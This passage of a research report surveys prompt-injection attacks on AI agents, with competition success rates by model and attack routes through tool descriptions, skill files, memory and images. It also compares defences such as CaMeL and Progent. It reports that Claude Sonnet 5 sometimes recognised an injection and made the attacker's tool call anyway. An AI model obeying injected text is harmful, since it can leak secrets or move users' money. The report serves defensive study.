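Participants successfully attacked every model. The success rate was lowest for Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5 percent, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3 percent. It was highest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5 models also had low rates, while the open-weight models, including the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, were generally less robust. Participants found at least one successful attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

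More capable models were not clearly safer. The correlation between attack success rate and score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, was −0.31, which could easily be due to chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85 percent on that test, but their attack success rates were 8.5 and 4.8 percent respectively. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than general capability.

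The headline rates understate how often the agents did something harmful, because they exclude attacks that worked but left a trace in the answer. Concealment makes an attack worse, but a user whose money is sent to a stranger still loses it if the agent mentions the transfer afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts and met the remaining conditions in about half of those. The published figures imply that Claude Opus 4.5 carried out the action in roughly 2 percent of attempts, four times its headline rate.

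Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn. Participants did have unusual advantages, since they could read the conversation and knew the exact action they had to cause. The organisers also asked providers to turn off their filters, and most models ran without the extended reasoning they would normally use.

But the published rate is an average over everyone's attempts, including beginners' early experiments, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. A skilled attacker with the same information would probably succeed more often than the average. The results are better evidence of how the models rank than of the risk to any particular user.

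The ranking seems fairly reliable, because participants saw the models under random names and most models attracted a similar number of attackers. Anthropic, whose models ranked first, proposed the competition and commented on its design, but Gray Swan ran it and the UK and US institutes received the full data.

Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. One group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. So an attacker doesn't always need to study a particular target, which weakens the argument that adaptive attacks are impractical. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training alone is not enough and that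 developers should also restrict what agents can do.

### Injection scores for commercial models

The models in the competition are no longer the newest. Most figures for later models come from system cards, in which developers describe the tests they ran on a new model before releasing it.

Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 includes results from a Gray Swan benchmark that gives the attacker several attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the comparison with other models.

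| Model | Developer | Attack success within 15 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8 |

With a single attempt, the rate was 0.2 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. The comparison comes from the developer of the leading model. However, an outside company designed the benchmark, and the ranking matches the competition's finding that Claude models were the most resistant.

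OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the success rate of indirect injections in OpenAI's own automated test fell from 3.77 to 0.21 percent. Claude Opus 5's rate is similar, at 0.2 percent, but the two rates come from different attacks in different tests, so they can't be used to judge which model is safer. OpenAI's test uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and OpenAI trained Astra with the same approach, so part of the improvement may be specific to attacks of that kind. OpenAI dropped two older injection tests from the card because recent models did too well on them for the results to be informative.

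Scores also depend on what the agent is doing and how the attack reaches it. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment, after 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through the screen with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. Within 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6 percent without additional safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded more often through tools and outside content than through the user's message.

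Safeguards outside the model can also make a large difference. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.8 worked in a browser with extended reasoning on, 31.5 percent of attempts succeeded without the additional safeguards and 0.5 percent succeeded with them. Customers get the lower rate, but the higher one is needed to see how much the product depends on those safeguards.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in browser tests across 129 scenarios. This is a great improvement, but 129 scenarios can't establish that the true rate is zero. If they were a random sample of the situations an agent meets, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3 percent of those situations, at the 95 percent confidence level. The article also reports that OpenAI acknowledged the previous December that prompt injection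 may never be fully solved.

### What a 1 percent success rate means

A low success rate for one attempt can still mean a high risk over many. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 percent and n at 100, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. It passes 50 percent after 69 attempts. With p at 0.2 percent, the chance is about 18 percent after 100 attempts and passes 50 percent after 347.

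Attackers can easily repeat an attempt by sending the same email to a hundred people or putting the same text on a hundred pages. This is why adaptive attackers' 1 percent success rate, as reported by Anthropic, still represents "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

However, real attempts are not independent. The table compares the formula with measured results, in percent. The Claude Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others come from the tests described above.

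| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2 | 15 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5 | 15 | 7.2 | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7 | 10 | 38 | 33.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7 | 100 | 99 | 63 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8 | 200 | almost 100 | 78.6 |

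The measured rates are always lower, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose attacks never work in half of the scenarios and succeed 2 percent of the time in the other half. The average success rate for one attempt is 1 percent. After 100 attempts, the attacker has an 87 percent chance of at least one success in the vulnerable half and none in the rest, so the average is 43 percent, compared with 63 percent if every scenario had a 1 percent rate. The 43 percent average understates the risk to a company whose agent is in the vulnerable half.

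The formula also leaves out what an attacker learns from a success. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same models, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. So once an attacker has found a text that works on an agent, its chance of working against the next user of that agent may be closer to 50 percent than to 1 percent, until the developer discovers and fixes the problem.

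## Which attacks and systems each defence covers

Each defence treats some text as hostile and the rest as trusted, so a developer has to know which routes an attacker could use before choosing a defence. In the table, "tool boundary" means the software that passes text and calls between the agent and its tools.

| Defence | Attack routes covered | What it trusts | Systems it fits | Access needed | What it leaves open |
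|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jatmo | Instructions in the data for one task | The training inputs | One fixed task without tools | A base model to fine-tune | False data, open-ended requests |
| StruQ and SecAlign | Instructions in text marked as data | The prompt, and the software that marks the data | Applications that keep prompt and data apart | Model weights | False data, automated attacks |
| Spotlighting | Instructions in text that the software marks | All unmarked text | Almost any application that reads text | Tool boundary | False data, images, adaptive attacks |
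| Detectors | Instructions in the text they scan | All text they don't scan | Almost any agent | Tool boundary | False data, false alarms |
| Task Shield | Instructions and calls that don't serve the request | The user's request, the judging model | Agents with clear requests | Tool boundary | Wrong arguments that fit the request |
| MELON | Tool results that cause a call by themselves | The user's request, tool descriptions | Agents that needn't follow outside instructions | Tool boundary and a second run | False answers, the agent's own mistakes |
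| ShieldAgent | Actions that break a written policy | The rules, and the models that apply them | Organisations with written policies | Tool boundary and the run's history | Harm that no rule forbids |
| Progent | Calls that break a permission rule | The rules and whoever writes them | Agents whose permitted arguments are known | Tool boundary | Permitted calls that do harm, false answers |
| CaMeL | Instructions in tool results, arguments from forbidden sources | The request, tool descriptions, labels and policies | Tasks that a model can plan in advance | Whole design | False answers, steps written in untrusted text |

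A developer can add spotlighting to almost any agent, because it changes only the text that the software passes to the model. It helps against an instruction in a bill if the software marks the bill. Tool descriptions normally reach the model unmarked, so spotlighting does nothing against instructions in them.

Progent checks each tool call against its rules, regardless of what text led to the call. If the rules allow transfers only to approved payees, Progent blocks a transfer to an attacker whether the instruction came from a bill, a tool description or the agent's memory. But someone has to know the approved payees in advance to write such a rule.

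The access column doesn't include human work. Ji and colleagues note that CaMeL needs a person to confirm its security labels, and that Progent's developers consider human-written rules safer than model-written ones.

### Tool descriptions

Most tests of these defences put the attacker's text in a tool result and assume the tool descriptions are safe. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside services. An MCP server sends a description of each of its tools, which can be free text of any length, and the agent's software copies it into the model's context. A malicious server can therefore give the agent instructions before the agent has opened any file. Those instructions can also concern another server's tool, so the attack can work even if the agent never calls the malicious server's tools.

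*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested this route on 18 models and 12 frameworks, mostly software libraries for building agents. Each agent had a legitimate server with five tools, a malicious server, and a folder containing a planted secret. The user's request was harmless. Attacks succeeded in 22.9 percent of cases across 45 scenarios, ranging from 0.4 percent for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7 percent for Amazon Nova Pro.

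These rates are a better measure of how often agents obeyed the attacker than of how much damage resulted. The secret reached the researchers' server in 12 percent of the successful attacks. In most of the others, the agent made the tool call the attacker wanted, but the tool was a dummy that sent nothing. In four of Claude Sonnet 5's ten failures, it identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the call anyway.

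The choice of framework made little difference on average, and none of the twelve deliberately checks descriptions. Nine had attack success rates between 23 and 26 percent. Pydantic AI's rate was lower (16.6 percent) because it refuses to register two tools with the same name, which blocked attacks that copied a legitimate tool's name. AG2's rate was 4.6 percent because it rarely completed the outgoing call. Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports with four vendors, who rejected all five. A developer therefore can't assume that the framework or the model's provider will check the descriptions.

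A simple scanner that looks for suspicious patterns rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. The false positives are a smaller weakness than the 25 missed scenarios, because people install tools rarely and can look into each alarm. The same false positive rate would be a serious problem for tool results, which an agent reads constantly. The owner also has to scan again whenever a server changes a description, but none of the frameworks compares new descriptions with old ones.

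Other scanners are more elaborate. According to *MCP-DPT* (2026), MCP-Guard first looks for fixed patterns, then uses a trained classifier for subtler attacks and an LLM for uncertain cases. MindGuard examines the model's attention data, which shows how strongly each part of the input affects the output. In its developers' tests, 94 to 99 percent of its alarms were correct, but Shaikh and Montaruli point out that commercial services don't give outsiders access to this data.

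Another option is to restrict which tools an agent can have. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that some developers offer directories of vetted tools. Users can add other tools and try them in an isolated environment before giving them real data.

*MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions on real MCP servers, recommends checking whether each call matches the user's intent. Task Shield does this, but it was tested on AgentDojo, where attacks arrive in tool results rather than tool descriptions. ClawGuard's permission rules improved resistance to the attacks in MCPTox.

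CaMeL may also be vulnerable, because its planning model has to know what the tools do. If a poisoned tool description got that model to write an attacker's account number into the program, the number would presumably be labelled "from user", like the file name in the program for the December bill. A policy that trusts values with that label would then allow the payment, though a fixed list of payees would still block it.

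### Skill files

Skill files are harder to defend because agents are supposed to follow the instructions in them, so a defence that made the model ignore every instruction in a skill file would make the file useless.

*Skill-Inject* (2026) presents a benchmark with 23 skills for work such as document processing, payments and healthcare. It contains 30 injections that an agent should never carry out and 41 that may be legitimate in some settings. For instance, copying finished reports to an outside server is normal if the company uses that server and theft if it doesn't, and no scanner can determine which from the file alone. The attacker can add one line to a skill and, in some cases, also supply a script for the agent to run.

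*MalSkillBench* (2026) reports that researchers have found malicious skills in public registries. The harmful part can be in the description that leads an agent to choose the skill, in its instructions or in its scripts, and researchers have studied the scripts less. Evidence about scanners is still limited. *SkillsMetric* (2026) describes a pattern-based scanner that detected all 11 of its test samples. With so few samples, the true miss rate could be as high as 24 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. *SkillsMetric* uses 266 samples of 16 attack types to test what such scanning can detect.

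Permission rules work without anyone having to judge whether a skill is malicious. If a skill for formatting invoices can only read and write files in one folder, a hidden instruction in it can damage those files but can't send them anywhere.

### Memory that outlasts the attack

Many agents save notes after a task and retrieve them later. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user prefers to have invoices forwarded. An agent without memory might forward one invoice, but an agent that saves the false preference might forward every later invoice too, long after the email has left its context.

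The test joined AgentDojo tasks into sequences, with each task as a separate session. The attacker's text appeared once, in a tool result during the first session, and could affect later sessions only through the agent's memory. With GPT-5.6-Luna and five memory systems, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in at least one later session in 15 to 46 percent of runs. Payloads refined for each memory system raised the rate for all five.

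The memory systems differed in how often they saved and retrieved the attacker's text. Four saved it in nearly every run, while Mem0, which extracts separate facts from each session, saved it in 61 percent. Graphiti, one of those four, retrieved it for only a third of later tasks. An agent that acted on the text could write new notes about what it had done, so deleting the original note might not remove the attack. When memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, the attack was less effective but still worked against four of the five systems.

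Any defence that depends on where text came from can fail if the agent has memory. When an email arrives as a tool result, the software can mark or scan it. But if the email contains an injected instruction and the agent saves it in a summary, the instruction later returns as the agent's own note. Unless the memory system recorded the note's origin, the software has no basis for treating it as outside text.

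*MemoryDojo* tests no defences, but other papers from 2026 do. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that a stronger system prompt, alone or with spotlighting, reduced the injection of false memories to nearly zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. It concludes that such prompts don't protect every model or reliably withstand adaptive attacks. *MemPoison* (2026) finds that defences applied when the agent saves a memory are much weaker against attacks that go beyond directly corrupting a record. Some records are harmful only in combination, or only when a later request triggers them, so a filter may find nothing wrong when the agent saves each one.

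*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes a defence that records each value's origin when the agent saves it. A value from an untrusted source can't determine where the agent sends data unless the system has separately raised its status. The paper reproduces four published attacks on eight models. With the defence, none of the 1,152 attempts succeeded, compared with 38.2 percent without it. The agents completed 264 of 384 ordinary tasks with or without the defence. Against one of the attacks, a model that judged the content of memories let 44 percent of attempts through.

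These results suggest that information-flow control works for memory, not only within a single task. But the defence's developers ran the tests themselves, using attacks that other researchers had designed for unprotected agents. ShieldAgent's tests also included false examples in memory, but measured whether it recognised policy violations, not whether it kept the memory free of false examples.

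### Images and screens

Attackers can also put instructions in a picture, such as a scanned bill or an advertisement on a web page. A model that accepts images reads the words from the pixels, so the words never pass through the software as text. StruQ's front-end therefore has no string to delete, datamarking has no spaces to replace, and a text detector has nothing to scan. Software could extract and check the words first, but it might read an image differently from the agent.

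Claude Opus 4.6 was much easier to attack when it operated a computer than when it worked in a restricted coding environment. But agents that operate a computer also read ordinary text on web pages, so the difference doesn't show how much of the risk comes from images.

Researchers have tested a few defences that can handle images. ShieldAgent can examine screenshots and did well on a benchmark of attacks on agents that read images. Foerster and colleagues' version of CaMeL keeps screen content from the planning model but remains vulnerable to branch steering. Permission rules and CaMeL's policies are less useful here because it is hard to determine what a click does.

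### False answers

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists malicious data as a separate route from indirect prompt injection. Its examples are a malicious software package and a false value for a financial parameter, neither of which needs to contain an instruction. The changed account number on the December bill is also malicious data in this sense.

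False data can also do harm without any tool call. If a user asks which of two suppliers is cheaper, a false price on a web page can lead the agent to give the wrong answer, and the user may then sign a contract based on that answer. Progent and ShieldAgent check actions and MELON compares tool calls, so they have nothing to block when the agent only gives an answer.

A model trained to ignore injected instructions may ignore one that would cause a wrong answer, although Meta SecAlign was much worse at this when the wrong answer was plausible. This training can't help when the text contains only a false fact. CaMeL's labels could at least let the software show which sources an answer depends on, so the user could check an important figure elsewhere.

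### Misuse that needs no injection

A malicious user, an ambiguous request or an agent that goes beyond its task can cause tool misuse without any injected text. Defences that separate instructions from data don't address these cases, because either the harmful instruction is in the trusted position or there isn't one.

Suppose the attacker is the user, such as an employee who asks a company's agent to send the customer database to a private address. StruQ trains the model to follow the user's prompt. Task Shield would find that the call serves the user's request, and MELON's masked run would find no instruction in the data. ShieldAgent could still apply the company's policy, and Progent could apply general rules that the employee can't change. Rules that a model writes from the user's request would be useless here, and so would asking the user for approval.

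Asking the user works much better when the request is ambiguous. If the folder contains two unpaid bills and the user says "pay the bill", no defence can determine which one the user meant. Asking which bill to pay removes the need to guess, whereas a payment limit only reduces the money lost to a wrong guess.

An agent may also understand the request but do more than the user wanted, such as deleting a bill after paying it. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that measures against attackers can also prevent such harm. Task Shield might flag the deletion as irrelevant to the request, and a permission rule could forbid it. The Forum also discusses granting each permission only when a task needs it and withdrawing it afterwards, which would limit such mistakes but make recurring tasks less convenient. It says the field still needs standard tests of how reliably agents handle sensitive tasks when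 nobody is attacking them.

### Combining defences for the December bill

Two defences protect better than one only if they fail in different cases. Suppose a detector and a judging model each miss 5 percent of injected payment requests. Together they miss 0.25 percent if their errors are independent, but still miss 5 percent if the same wording gets past both.

The table shows what some combinations of defences should do for a household that pays its bills through an agent. The entries are inferences from how the defences work, not test results. "Payee list" means a Progent rule that allows payments only to approved accounts. The last column assumes the bill is genuine.

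| Combination | Instruction in the bill to pay an attacker | Changed account number | Instruction in a tool description to pay an attacker | Same bill paid twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecAlign, spotlighting and a detector | Often stops it | Misses it | Usually misses it | Misses it |
| Task Shield and AlignmentCheck | Often stops it | Misses it | May stop it | May stop it |
| Spotlighting and a payee list | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Misses it |
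| CaMeL and a payee list | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Misses it if the user asks again |
| Payee list and a record of paid bills | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |

SecAlign, spotlighting and a detector all assume that the attack is an instruction in text the software treats as untrusted. Using all three may stop more of the instructions placed in a bill, but none of them checks whether the bill's account number is correct. Task Shield and AlignmentCheck also make similar assumptions to each other, because both use a language model to judge whether an action fits the user's request.

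A payee list adds protection to any of these because it uses information that doesn't come from the bill. Spotlighting is still worth adding because an agent that ignores the injected instruction can pay the real bill instead of repeatedly proposing a transfer that Progent blocks. CaMeL with a payee list takes more work to build, but its fixed program also prevents a series of small unwanted payments to approved accounts.

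If CaMeL's policy and the payee list both rely on the bank's records, however, a fraudulent account in those records defeats both. None of the combinations catches an inflated amount. If someone changes 98.70 to 480 on a genuine supplier's bill, the payee is correct and the amount is below the limit of 500. Comparing the amount with earlier bills and asking the user about a large increase would help.

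Ling and colleagues also recommend different combinations of defences for different agents. They think nearly every agent that can act on the outside world needs limits on its tools. Coding agents also need an isolated environment for running commands, and agents with memory need a record of where each memory came from and a way to revoke it. They present these recommendations as an interpretation of the literature, not a validated standard.

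### Where research is thin

Researchers have studied these routes unevenly. Of the 247 papers Ling and colleagues reviewed, 142 address prompt injection, 43 unsafe user instructions, 34 malicious tools and 24 memory poisoning. A paper can appear in several categories. Ling and colleagues don't count images separately among the main threat surfaces, though they cite VPI-Bench, a benchmark for visual injection against agents that use computers.

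The counts measure attention, not how serious a threat is or how good the evidence is. About two-thirds of the papers were preprints, and the collection ends in April 2026, before most of the memory studies described above. Still, Ling and colleagues found few defences that track where stored information came from or let people revoke it.

Researchers also report attack success far more often than the drawbacks of defences. Attack success rate appears in 129 of the papers, utility in 22, false positive rate in 13, latency in 8, and spending or compute use in 7. Developers will therefore usually have to measure how often a defence interrupts legitimate payments on their own systems.
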